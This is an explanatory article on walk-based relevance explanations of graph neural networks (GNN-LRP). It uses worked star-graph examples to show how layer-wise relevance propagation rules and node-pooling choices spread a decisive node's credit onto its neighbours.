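# Why walk-based explanations of graph neural networks give importance to irrelevant neighbours

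## How a prediction is divided among walks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The nodes might be atoms and the edges chemical bonds, or the nodes might be words and the edges grammatical links. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. Each layer of the network recomputes every node's features from those of its neighbours, and the network then uses the final features to make a prediction, such as whether a molecule is likely to cause mutations.

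The weights of a trained GNN do not show why it made its prediction for a particular molecule, so researchers have built methods that divide a single prediction into scores. A part's relevance is the share of the output that a method assigns to that part of the input or network. Most methods score nodes or edges, but a smaller family scores walks, the node-to-node routes along which information travelled through the layers. When one node determines the prediction, these finer explanations often make its neighbours look important too. This happens because of how the scores are calculated, which follows from how a GNN uses its graph.

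### From layers to walks

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, introduced the walk-based method GNN-LRP. They describe a GNN as a stack of $T$ layers with two steps in each. In the aggregate step, every node adds up the features of its neighbours, weighted by the strength of each connection. In the combine step, a small neural network, the same one for every node, turns that sum into the node's new features:

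$$Z_t = \Lambda H_{t-1}, \qquad H_t = C_t(Z_t)$$

Here $H_{t-1}$ is a table with one row of features per node after $t-1$ layers, and $H_0$ holds the nodes' initial features. $\Lambda$ represents the graph as a table of connection strengths. Its entry $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the connection between nodes $J$ and $K$, and is zero where there is no edge. $C_t$ is the combine step. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple and common kind of GNN, this step multiplies the sum by a matrix of trained weights $W_t$ and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU).

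Designers usually add a self-loop to every node, a connection from the node to itself, because otherwise a node's new features would depend only on its neighbours. After the last layer, a readout function produces the output, often by averaging the features of all nodes and passing the average through a final layer. Stacking layers lets each node receive information from farther away. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (Esders, Schnake and colleagues, 2024) examines molecular models in which atoms exchange information directly only within a cutoff distance, so it takes several layers for distant atoms to affect one another.

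An ordinary network meets its input once, at the bottom. A GNN meets its node features once but its graph $T$ times, since $\Lambda$ appears in every aggregate step. The consequence is easiest to see in a stripped-down network with two layers, one feature $x_I$ per node, all weights equal to 1, no ReLU, and a readout that adds up the final features. Its output is

$$f = \sum_{I}\sum_{J}\sum_{K} x_I\,\lambda_{IJ}\,\lambda_{JK}$$

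Each term is the starting feature of node $I$ multiplied by the strengths of the connections from $I$ to $J$ and from $J$ to $K$. If either connection is missing, the term is zero, so the nonzero terms correspond to sequences $(I, J, K)$ that follow the graph's edges and self-loops. Such a sequence is called a walk. It lists the input node first, then one node for each layer, so a network of $T$ layers has walks of $T$ steps and $T+1$ nodes.

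A walk can visit the same node more than once. The walk $(K, K, K)$ never leaves $K$, and $(J, K, J)$ goes from $J$ to $K$ and back. The order of the visits can matter a good deal. In *Peering inside the black box*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024) applied GNN-LRP to simplified models of liquids that represent each molecule as a single bead. Their networks had three layers, so every walk had four positions. For water, walks over three beads without a self-loop, such as $(i, j, k, i)$, lowered the predicted energy and favoured angles of about 50 to 60 degrees between the molecules. Walks over three beads with a self-loop, such as $(i, i, j, k)$, mostly raised the energy, so a list of the beads visited would not distinguish the two kinds of walk.

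### Why walks and not nodes

Before GNN-LRP, one standard approach treated the GNN as a function of its starting features $H_0$, a table with one row per node, and divided the output among the rows. Schnake and colleagues object that a node's score may then reflect only its role in the first layer, although the node also relays and transforms information in every later layer. They add that a reader cannot tell from the score whether the node matters by itself or through its connections to others.

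In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) explained a GNN that predicts whether molecules are mutagenic. A nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) together with the neighbouring ring of carbon atoms was a strong indicator of mutagenicity. Scores for single atoms missed this joint contribution, but scores that accounted for combinations of atoms recovered it, in line with earlier experimental work.

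The remedy that Schnake and colleagues chose was to treat the graph $\Lambda$ as the true input and to divide the prediction among combinations of connections. For the stripped-down network above, the formula already does that. Real networks contain ReLUs, and there the argument needs one more step. For a given input, each ReLU either lets its value through or blocks it. Multiplying every connection strength by the same positive number $s$ changes no signs, so the pattern of open and blocked ReLUs stays the same, and each layer contributes one more factor of $s$ to the output:

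$$f(s\Lambda) = s^T f(\Lambda)$$

For inputs that share this pattern, the network's output is a polynomial in the connection strengths, and every term is a product of exactly $T$ of those strengths.

A Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives at a reference point, can isolate these terms. Most explanation methods use only first derivatives, which capture the effect of each input on its own. Schnake and colleagues expand to order $T$, with $s\Lambda$ as the reference point, and let $s$ shrink towards zero. The lower-order terms then vanish and the higher-order terms are already zero, so the terms of order $T$ add up to the prediction. The proof assumes that the combine and readout steps are made of linear pieces and that scaling their input scales their output by the same factor. Biases, the constants that many networks add before each ReLU, break the second assumption.

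Each term in this expansion belongs to an unordered collection of $T$ edges. A walk also specifies the layer in which information crosses each edge. In a two-layer network, for example, the edge between $J$ and $K$ together with $K$'s self-loop can make up the walk $(J, K, K)$, in which information crosses the edge in the first layer, or $(K, K, J)$, in which it crosses in the second. The scores of the two walks add up to the score of the collection. Walks are also more practical, because they follow the layers of the network and a computer can therefore calculate their scores one layer at a time.

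### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The tool for that job predates GNN-LRP. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to show which pixels of an image led a classifier to its answer. LRP starts with the output value and passes it backwards. At each neuron it divides the relevance that has arrived there among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

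$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} h_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

In this rule, $h_j$ is the activation (the output value) of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ is the relevance already assigned to $k$. The numerator is the contribution of $j$ to $k$, and the denominator is the sum of all contributions to $k$. The fractions for each neuron $k$ add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and the scores of the inputs add up to the prediction, which is called the conservation rule.

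Conservation ensures that relevance scores have the correct total, but not that the individual scores are right. Suppose a model adds two contributions, 6 and −2, and outputs 4. The proportional rule gives the inputs relevances of 6 and −2. A rule that split the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give them 3 and 1. Both pairs add up to 4, but the second hides the fact that one input lowered the output. Bach and colleagues conclude from a similar example that a decomposition can satisfy conservation without being unique or meaningful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, adds that under some LRP rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance.

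### The GNN-LRP rule

Ordinary LRP merges, at each neuron, all the relevance that arrives from above. GNN-LRP keeps a record of the nodes through which the relevance came. For a GCN, Schnake and colleagues give the rule

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\ldots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

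Capital letters stand for nodes in consecutive layers ($J$ below $K$, and $K$ below $L$), and small letters stand for the neurons inside them, one per feature. $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance that has reached neuron $k$ of node $K$ through $L$ and the later nodes of the walk. $R_{jKL\ldots}$ is the part of that relevance that passes on to neuron $j$ of node $J$. The denominator sums over every neuron of every node connected to $K$, including $K$ itself if it has a self-loop. The user chooses $\gamma \geq 0$.

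As an example of the rule in a single backward step, suppose node $K$ has a self-loop and one neighbour, $J$, and both connections have strength 1. Each node has two features in the lower layer: $J$ has 2 and 1, and $K$ has 1 and 3. In the layer above, a neuron $k$ in node $K$ has weight 2 on the first feature and −1 on the second. The contribution of $J$ is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and the contribution of $K$ through its self-loop is 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. The neuron's activation is their sum, 2. If the readout passes this value unchanged to the output, the relevance at $k$ is also 2. With $\gamma = 0$, node $J$ receives 3/2 of it, which is 3, and $K$ receives −1/2 of it, which is −1.

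Now set $\gamma$ to 1. The positive weight grows from 2 to 4, while the negative weight stays at −1. The contributions become 7 for $J$ and 1 for $K$, and the same relevance of 2 splits differently:

| γ | Relevance passed to J | Relevance passed to K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Node $K$ now counts slightly in favour of the prediction instead of against it, although neither the network nor its input has changed. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives the usual reason for accepting this tilt towards positive contributions, that it makes explanations more robust. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator comes close to zero and the fractions become very large. A higher $\gamma$ enlarges the positive side and moves the denominator away from zero. In the example,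 the denominator rises from 2 to 8 as $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) proves in general that each positive share shrinks as $\gamma$ grows if the neuron also has negative inputs. If all the weights into a neuron are positive, $\gamma$ has no effect, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount.

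With $\gamma = 0$ the method reduces to a simpler one that Schnake and colleagues call GNN-GI, for "gradient times input". At each step it multiplies the strength of a connection by the rate at which the quantity being explained changes with that strength. In the example, the connection from $J$ has a strength of 1 and the output changes with it at a rate of 3, so the product is 3, as in the first row of the table. Schnake and colleagues use GNN-GI as a baseline, noting that its scores may leave a large part of the prediction unassigned in networks with biases and that gradients become noisy in deep networks. They set $\gamma$ to 2 and 1 in the two layers of a network trained on artificial graphs, and to 3 for a network that judges the sentiment of sentences. For SchNet, a GNN that predicts molecular properties, they had to use zero because of the structure of its layers, so GNN-LRP and GNN-GI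 gave the same result.

The relevance of 3 that reached $J$ is spread over its two neurons, as 4 and −1, and the next application of the rule divides each of these among the nodes that fed $J$ one layer further down. After $T$ steps the calculation reaches the input layer, where adding up a walk's relevance over the neurons of its last node gives the walk's score. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) compare this to a particle that hops backwards through the network and picks a neuron in each layer with a certain probability. The relevance of a route through individual neurons, like the probability of the particle's path, is a product with one factor per hop. Unlike probabilities, these factors can be negative or larger than 1, as the 3/2 and −1/2 above were. A walk's score is the sum of the relevance of many such routes, and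 Xiong and colleagues point out that it can therefore be high even when every route is weak. Every step conserves relevance, so the scores of all walks add up to the prediction, even though the number of walks grows exponentially with depth.

### A score for a sequence

A walk score belongs to a whole sequence of nodes, but most readers of an explanation want to know which node mattered. If the walk $(I, J, K)$ has a relevance of 5, the rule doesn't determine how much of that is due to $I$, $J$ or $K$. Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025) met a related difficulty in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, when looking for ways to explain a model of plants and their pollinators. They judged relevance-propagation methods harder to interpret because the scores refer to the whole network and not just to its input layer. The problem is worst when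 the graph has a decisive node, one whose features or position determine the prediction, so that removing it changes the output most. Its relevance is then divided among walks, many of which include other nodes. In a star-shaped graph, for example, every walk between two leaves passes through the centre. Schnake and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an artificial graph of 20 nodes that all started with the same feature. The walks that contributed most either stayed at the best-connected node or passed through it, while walks confined to poorly connected nodes counted for little or slightly against the prediction. A reader who marks every node on the strongest walks will also mark some of those poorly connected nodes. Their apparent relevance is an example of credit spreading, the assignment of a decisive node's relevance to neighbours that share walks with it.

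## How one node's credit spreads over many walks

Credit spreading does not require a bug or a badly chosen setting. It follows from the way GNN-LRP defines a walk score, and the argument has five steps:

1. The scores of all walks add up to the prediction.
2. Each score belongs to a whole walk and not to any one node on it.
3. A well-connected node lies on many of the walks in its part of the graph.
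4. Nearly all of those walks also contain at least one of its neighbours.
5. Most of a decisive node's relevance therefore lies on walks that contain other nodes as well.

By definition, the method conserves relevance and scores whole walks. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) treats relevance as a measure, like weight or volume, so a neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all walks that pass through it. The walk $(D, a, D)$ therefore counts in full towards the totals for both $D$ and $a$. Because the totals for different nodes overlap, they can add up to more than the prediction.

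The steps about connections are facts about graphs, so we can check them on a small one. In this example, a centre $D$ is joined to three leaves, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and every node has a self-loop. We write $DaD$ for the walk $(D, a, D)$. A two-layer network on this star has 28 walks, and only three of them ($aaa$, $bbb$ and $ccc$) avoid $D$. Of the 25 walks that contain $D$, 24 also contain a leaf, the exception being $DDD$.

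### The star worked by hand

$D$ has the feature 1 and each leaf has the feature 0. In each layer, every node divides its value equally among itself and its neighbours. $D$ therefore keeps 1/4 of its value and sends 1/4 to each of its three neighbours, while a leaf keeps half and sends half to $D$. All weights are 1, there is no ReLU, and the readout adds up the final values of all nodes.

After the first layer, each of the four nodes holds 1/4. In the second layer, $D$ receives 1/16 from itself and 1/8 from each of the three leaves, for a total of 7/16. Each leaf receives 1/16 from $D$ and 1/8 from itself, and so holds 3/16. The output is 7/16 + 3 × 3/16 = 1.

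GNN-LRP now runs backwards from these final values. $D$ starts with a relevance of 7/16, of which 1/16 came from $D$ itself and 1/8 from each leaf, so the rule sends those amounts back along the same connections. One layer further down, each node's value came entirely from $D$, so all the relevance ends at $D$. $DDD$ therefore scores 1/16 and $DaD$ scores 1/8. The same steps from the final value of $a$ give 1/16 for $DDa$ and 1/8 for $Daa$.

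| Walks | Number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| DDa, DDb, DDc | 3 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| Daa, Dbb, Dcc | 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| DaD, DbD, DcD | 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| All walks that start at a leaf | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Walks that include a leaf hold 15/16 of the relevance. The six strongest walks all include a leaf, and $DDD$ ties for the lowest score among the ten walks that start at $D$. This is because $D$ splits its value four ways and a leaf only two, so a step at a leaf reduces a walk's score less than a step at $D$.

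The leaves nevertheless add no value of their own. If a user deletes all three and runs the model again, $D$ sends only to itself, so it keeps its full value through both layers and the output is still 1. If the user deletes $D$ instead, the output is 0.

This result depends on the model recalculating the division after the deletion. If $D$ still sent only 1/4 of its value to itself and the rest were lost, the output would fall to 1/16, the score of $DDD$. The walk scores correctly describe how the value travelled through the full star, but they poorly predict what the model would do without the leaves. How much relevance the leaves get as nodes depends on pooling, the rule that turns walk scores into node scores.

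### The effect of degree and depth

The same arithmetic works for a node $D$ with $d$ neighbours in a network of $T$ layers. In each layer $D$ keeps a fraction $1/(d+1)$ of the value that has stayed with it so far, so the walk that never leaves $D$ has the score

$$R_{DD\ldots D} = \left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{T}$$

A walk that leaves $D$ must first visit one of its neighbours. So if $D$ is the only node with a nonzero feature, all the remaining relevance lies on walks that contain a neighbour of $D$, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

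| Neighbours of D | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1000 |

With nine neighbours and three layers, 99.9% of the relevance lies on walks that contain a neighbour. If those neighbours are leaves, 136 walks start at $D$, and an even split would give each about 0.007. The walk that stays at $D$ gets 0.001, less than a seventh of an even share.

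Real GCNs often divide each connection instead by the square root of the product of the two nodes' numbers of connections, counting self-loops. On the three-leaf star this raises the output to about 1.23, and $DDD$ holds about 5% of it, compared with 6% before. Deleting the leaves would lower the output from 1.23 to 1, so the leaves would have a modest effect of their own.

### Influence as a random walk

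A closely related result predates GNN-LRP. In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) studied how strongly one node's starting features affect another's final features. They measured the influence of node $y$ on node $x$ by summing the absolute derivatives of every final feature of $x$ with respect to every starting feature of $y$. Dividing this by the total influence of all nodes on $x$ gives the influence distribution of $x$, which shows where its final features come from.

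Xu and colleagues considered a GCN in which every node averages the features of itself and its neighbours. They proved that, for $k$ layers, the influence distribution of $x$ is, in expectation, the distribution of a $k$-step random walk starting at $x$. At each step the walker stays or moves to a neighbour, with equal probability for every option. The proof assumes that all paths through the network are equally likely to pass their ReLUs, which may not hold in a trained network. However, the influence distributions they plotted for trained GCNs looked much like those of random walks.

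The scores in the star example are the probabilities of such a random walk, except that it runs in the opposite direction. A walker who starts at $D$ moves to $a$ with probability 1/4 and stays there with probability 1/2, which gives 1/8 for $Daa$. This walk runs forward from the input because each node in the star divides what it sends. In an averaging GCN, each node divides up what it receives, so the walk runs backwards from the output.

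Influence is coarser than a walk score because it merges all the routes between two nodes. A random walk from $D$ is back at $D$ after two steps with probability 7/16. Of this, 1/16 comes from staying at $D$ and 6/16 from round trips through a leaf, so the total alone doesn't show how much influence $D$ keeps to itself.

The shape of the graph determines how fast walks spread. Xu and colleagues compared random walks from two parts of a Google Plus social network. A walk from the densely connected core soon covered almost the entire graph, while one from a tree-like part reached only a small fraction of the nodes until it entered the core after five steps and spread quickly. In a dense region like the core, the number of steps needed for an almost even spread grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Two decisive nodes in the same graph and model can therefore share their walks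 with very different numbers of neighbours.

In *Aggregation Dispersion*, Ed-dib and Aboussalah (2026) measure the average distance between the distributions of random walks from all possible starting nodes. If the rule for each step is fixed, this distance never increases as layers are added. It reaches zero exactly when the matrix of $k$-step probabilities has rank one. All its rows are then identical, so the end of a walk carries no information about its beginning. How fast the distance shrinks depends on the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the one-step matrix.

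The star is already close to that point. After one step, a random walk is at $D$ with probability 1/4 if it began there and 1/2 if it began at a leaf. After two steps the probabilities are 7/16 and 3/8, and both approach 2/5 as the walk continues. Ed-dib and Aboussalah also compared their measure, which needs only the graph, with the accuracy of trained networks of different depths. The mean absolute correlation across 14 model configurations and 11 datasets was 0.721, which suggests that the mixing matters in trained models as well as idealised ones.

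Residual connections slow the spread by adding a node's previous features to its new ones. Xu and colleagues found that GCNs with these connections behave roughly like "lazy" random walks, which are more likely to stay at the current node. If every node kept half of its value at each step, the walk that never leaves $D$ would score $(1/2)^T$ regardless of degree. With nine neighbours and three layers, that is 1/8 instead of 1/1000.

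### What the LRP rule adds

All contributions in the star are positive, so the scores are the same for every value of $\gamma$ in the LRP rule. In a trained network, there are both positive and negative contributions, and the choice of rule can add to the spread.

Suppose a neuron in $D$ receives a contribution of 2 from $D$ itself. Leaf $a$ contributes +1 through one of its features and −1 through another, so its net contribution is zero. The neuron's activation is 2, and so is its relevance. The rule with $\gamma = 0$ returns all of this to $D$. With $\gamma = 1$ the positive contributions double, to 4 for $D$ and 2 − 1 = 1 for the leaf, and the leaf receives a fifth of the relevance. As $\gamma$ grows further, the rule approaches the $z^+$ rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

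$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{\max(0,\, h_j w_{jk})}{\sum_{j'} \max(0,\, h_{j'} w_{j'k})}\, R_k$$

| Rule | Relevance passed to D | Relevance passed to leaf a |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| γ = 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| z⁺ | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The leaf has no net effect on the neuron in any of the three rows. It still receives a third of the relevance under the $z^+$ rule, because the rule counts the leaf's positive contributions and ignores the negative contributions that cancel them.

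Each layer of the $z^+$ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares, so a whole backward pass multiplies it by a product of such matrices. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, this product tends towards a rank-one matrix over many layers, with all its columns pointing in the same direction. The same pattern of relevance then comes out at the bottom whatever distribution enters at the top, and only its overall size or sign can change.

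An example with two neurons per layer shows why. Each neuron passes 3/4 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 1/4 to the other one. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, the split is 0.75 to 0.25 after one layer, 0.625 to 0.375 after two and about 0.52 to 0.48 after five. If it starts at the right neuron, the split after five layers is about 0.48 to 0.52, so the explanation hardly depends on which neuron was decisive.

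Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passes 3/2 of its relevance straight down and −1/2 across, the shares still add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. But starting scores of (1, 0) become (1.5, −0.5) after one layer and (2.5, −1.5) after two, and the difference between the two neurons doubles with every layer. Raising $\gamma$ limits such large opposing scores but risks more spreading.

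Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers. They inserted pairs of random relevance vectors at an upper layer, passed them down through the network and compared the directions of the resulting vectors. With the $z^+$ rule in a small six-layer network, the median cosine similarity was above 0.999999, where 1 means an identical direction. In VGG-16, a larger image network, the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost the same. The directions did not converge with gradient times input, the counterpart of $\gamma = 0$.

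### How far this carries over to graphs

The theorem is about matrices, so it is not limited to image networks. Xiong and colleagues observe in their work on subgraphs that a GNN unrolled layer by layer is an ordinary feed-forward network. The theorem's conditions are harder to transfer. The matrices must approach a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when they have no nonzero entry in the same place. In any single GNN layer, this is true of the columns for two nodes that are not connected and have no neighbour in common, because they pass their relevance to entirely different nodes.

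Sixt and colleagues describe the same limit for image networks. When a layer's filters do not overlap, relevance converges only within each image location. When they do overlap, relevance converges across the whole image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers. By analogy, relevance in a GNN should converge first within neighbourhoods and only later across the graph. All nodes in the star share $D$, so their relevance mixes immediately, while mixing along a long chain of atoms would take many layers.

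A second reason for caution is that the theorem concerns infinite products, while researchers have often applied GNN-LRP to networks with only two or three layers. They also tend to use moderate values of $\gamma$, which allow some shares to remain negative. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments on searching for relevant walks, more than half of the strongest routes through individual neurons had positive scores once $\gamma$ was at least 0.2, but many could still have been negative. In a shallow GNN, dividing value among neighbours probably causes more spreading than convergence to rank one. However, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, found the $z^+$ rule more diffuse than the $\gamma$ rule on structured patterns, though they used LRP scores for nodes rather than walks.

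Convergence may be harder to avoid in graphs than in images. In an image network, a user can avoid it by choosing gradient times input. In a GNN, the graph contributes a matrix without negative entries to every backward step, whichever rule the user chooses. In *Backward Oversmoothing*, Keriven (2025) analysed how this affects the error signal that training sends back through a deep GNN. In the middle layers, the signal tends towards a fixed pattern over the nodes. If nodes average their neighbours' features, the pattern is proportional to each node's number of connections. For an averaging version of the star, with self-loops counted, the pattern would be 0.4 for $D$ and 0.2 for each leaf, whatever the original distribution of errors.

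Keriven's result is about gradients, not LRP, and its assumptions are fairly strict. The weights must not be too large, the forward features must already have become similar across nodes, and the activation function must be smoother than ReLU. The proof does not cover skip connections, and the main illustration is a 100-layer network. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by each node's features, which can restore some contrast between nodes. In the star, the leaves have feature 0, so no walk that starts at a leaf receives any relevance, no matter how uniform the gradient is.

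The matrices in LRP also depend on the activations, so they change from layer to layer, whereas the simplest results on random walks use one fixed matrix. *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) covers changing matrices for the forward pass. Their product still converges to a matrix whose rows are all the same if the matrices all belong to the same graph, their entries are non-negative, each row adds up to 1, and the nonzero entries stay above some minimum. The graph must also be ergodic, meaning that a random walk on it settles into a single long-run distribution.

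The shares in the $z^+$ rule are also non-negative and add up to 1 for each neuron. But they can be arbitrarily small, and they link neurons instead of whole nodes, so the result supports the expectation of convergence but does not prove it. The result does not apply to the $\gamma$ rule, because that rule has negative shares.

### Replies to the rank-one account

Part of the evidence against LRP came from randomisation tests, in which researchers replace the weights of a network's upper layers with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes. Sixt and colleagues found that many LRP explanations hardly changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a good explanation should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the input, the upper layers cannot either, so that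 part's relevance should be low both before and after randomisation. In their example, the surface of a lake and the grass stayed irrelevant when they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16. They also proved that random noise scores well in such tests, because two noisy maps never resemble each other.

Binder and colleagues also report that several LRP variants clearly outperformed gradient methods in a test that blurred the most relevant regions of an image and tracked the model's output. This result weakens any argument that dismisses LRP because of a randomisation test. It does not affect the theorem, which does not use randomised models, or the experiment with random relevance vectors, which does not change the model's weights.

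Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a different cause. In their theory, rules that filter out negative terms combine the weights of active neurons in a way that reproduces the input, and random weights do this as well as trained ones. The theory also covers methods that do not multiply non-negative matrices. To compare the two accounts, they deleted most of the upper weights of VGG-16 instead of randomising them. The explanations changed markedly, whereas on their reading the rank-one account predicts no change.

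That reading is somewhat too strong. Sixt and colleagues claim complete insensitivity only for full convergence, and they accept that the upper layers of a convolutional network can still raise or lower the relevance of whole image regions. Deleting almost all of a layer's weights also leaves many zeros in its matrix, so the theorem's conditions may no longer hold. The experiment is better evidence that VGG-16 converges incompletely than that it doesn't converge at all.

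Newer variants of LRP still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, which applies LRP after rewriting a network as the difference of two convex functions. When the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 were given random weights, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations was about 1.00, although their structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56. The paper attributes the stability to gradients that shrink as they pass down through the rewritten network, so the deeper the split, the less sensitive the explanations are to the upper layers.

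## How walk scores become node scores

GNN-LRP scores walks, so a user who wants to know which nodes mattered has to choose a rule for pooling walk scores into node scores. On the star from the previous section, where only $D$ has a nonzero feature, the same 28 walk scores can give a leaf either zero or the same score as $D$, depending on the rule.

### The rules applied to the star

The simplest rules use a single position in the walk. First-node pooling gives a walk's whole score to the node where the walk starts. Every walk with a nonzero score starts at $D$, so $D$ gets 1 and the leaves get 0. Last-node pooling gives the score to the node where the walk ends. $DDD$ and the three round trips such as $DaD$ end at $D$, which gets 1/16 + 3/8 = 7/16. $DDa$ and $Daa$ end at $a$, which gets 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16. Pooling by the middle node instead gives all four nodes 1/4.

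Pooling by one position never counts a walk twice. Xiong and colleagues also fix the total relevance of all walks at 1 so that scores from different layers are comparable. Unlike a neuron, which belongs to one layer, a graph node appears in every layer. $D$ therefore has the scores 1, 1/4 and 7/16, and the user must pick one or combine them.

Any-visit pooling gives each node the sum of the scores of all walks that contain it, at any position. $D$ gets 1, because it is on every walk with a nonzero score. Leaf $a$ is on $DDa$, $Daa$ and $DaD$, so it gets 5/16. The four node scores add up to 31/16, almost twice the prediction, because a walk that contains two nodes is counted for both.

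In a linear network, a node's score still measures how much the output would fall if the node were removed and every other connection kept its strength, because this removes exactly the walks through that node. The output of the star would fall by 5/16 without $a$ and by 1 without $D$. These two numbers can't be added, because some walks pass through both nodes and would be counted twice.

Equal-share pooling avoids the double counting by dividing each walk's score equally among the distinct nodes on it. $D$ keeps all of $DDD$'s score and half of the rest, which gives 1/16 + 15/32 = 17/32. Each leaf gets half of 5/16, or 5/32. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives the same numbers. It averages what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are nodes, and a walk's score counts once all of its nodes have joined. $DaD$ counts only when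 both $a$ and $D$ have joined, so they split its score equally, although only $D$ supplied any signal.

Highest-walk pooling gives each node the score of the strongest walk that contains it. Researchers have used this rule in a test with planted motifs. On the star, it gives every node the same score, because the strongest walks, such as $DaD$, contain both $D$ and a leaf.

In the table, $R_W$ is the score of walk $W$ and $n_W$ is the number of distinct nodes on it.

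| Pooling rule | Score of node v | D | Each leaf | Sum over nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First node | sum of $R_W$ over walks that start at v | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle node | sum of $R_W$ over walks with v in the middle | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Last node | sum of $R_W$ over walks that end at v | 7/16 | 3/16 | 1 |
| Any visit | sum of $R_W$ over walks that contain v | 1 | 5/16 | 31/16 |
| Equal shares | sum of $R_W / n_W$ over walks that contain v | 17/32 | 5/32 | 1 |
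| Highest walk | largest $R_W$ among walks that contain v | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The pooling methods differ more when some walks have negative scores, which none do in the star. Suppose a node lies on one walk with a score of 3 and another with a score of −3. Any-visit pooling adds these to get 0, so the node looks irrelevant, while highest-walk pooling uses only the 3.

### Why first-node pooling is ordinary LRP

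First-node pooling gives the leaves of the star no credit, which seems to solve credit spreading, but it also discards the information about walks that GNN-LRP added. Schnake and colleagues state that it gives the same node scores as an older approach, which they take from Pope and colleagues, of dividing the output among the starting features. With LRP, that approach is ordinary node-level LRP.

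GNN-LRP and ordinary LRP give each neuron the same total relevance because each backward step is linear in the relevance that arrives. Suppose neuron $k$ passes a fraction $q$ of its relevance to neuron $j$. GNN-LRP splits the relevance at $k$ into one part for each route it took, and multiplies each part by $q$. Ordinary LRP adds the parts first and multiplies the sum by $q$. The totals at $j$ are the same, and this holds in every layer down to the input.

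The equivalence also saves a lot of computation. To score a single walk, Schnake and colleagues mask each layer so that relevance passes only through the walk's node in that layer. Removing a layer's mask gives the same result as summing the walk scores over all nodes in that layer. With all the masks above the input removed, one backward pass gives the first-node scores, so there is no need to list the walks.

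A user can also keep some of the masks. Schnake and colleagues did this for the image network VGG-16, which has too many walks to list. They kept the masks only at the input and output of each block of layers, so each score belonged to a pair of positions, one where the signal entered the block and one where it left. On the star, this kind of pooling would give 7/16 to the pair $(D, D)$ and 3/16 to each pair of $D$ and a leaf. These scores would not show that most of the relevance returning to $D$ had passed through a leaf.

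### A star in which all features are equal

First-node pooling works on the star because $D$ is decisive because of its feature, and features enter the network at the first position in a walk. A node can also be decisive because of its position in the graph. Suppose all four nodes have the feature 1, and each layer adds a node's own value to those of its neighbours without normalising. After one layer, $D$ holds 4 and each leaf holds 2. After two layers, $D$ holds 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 and each leaf holds 2 + 4 = 6, so the output is 10 + 3 × 6 = 28.

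Each of the 28 walks now has a score of 1. Ten of them start at $D$ and six start at each leaf, so first-node pooling gives $D$ a score of 10 and the leaves a total of 18. But if the user deletes $D$, each leaf has only its self-loop left and the output falls to 3.

| All features equal to 1 | D | Each leaf | Sum over nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First node | 10 | 6 | 28 |
| Middle node | 16 | 4 | 28 |
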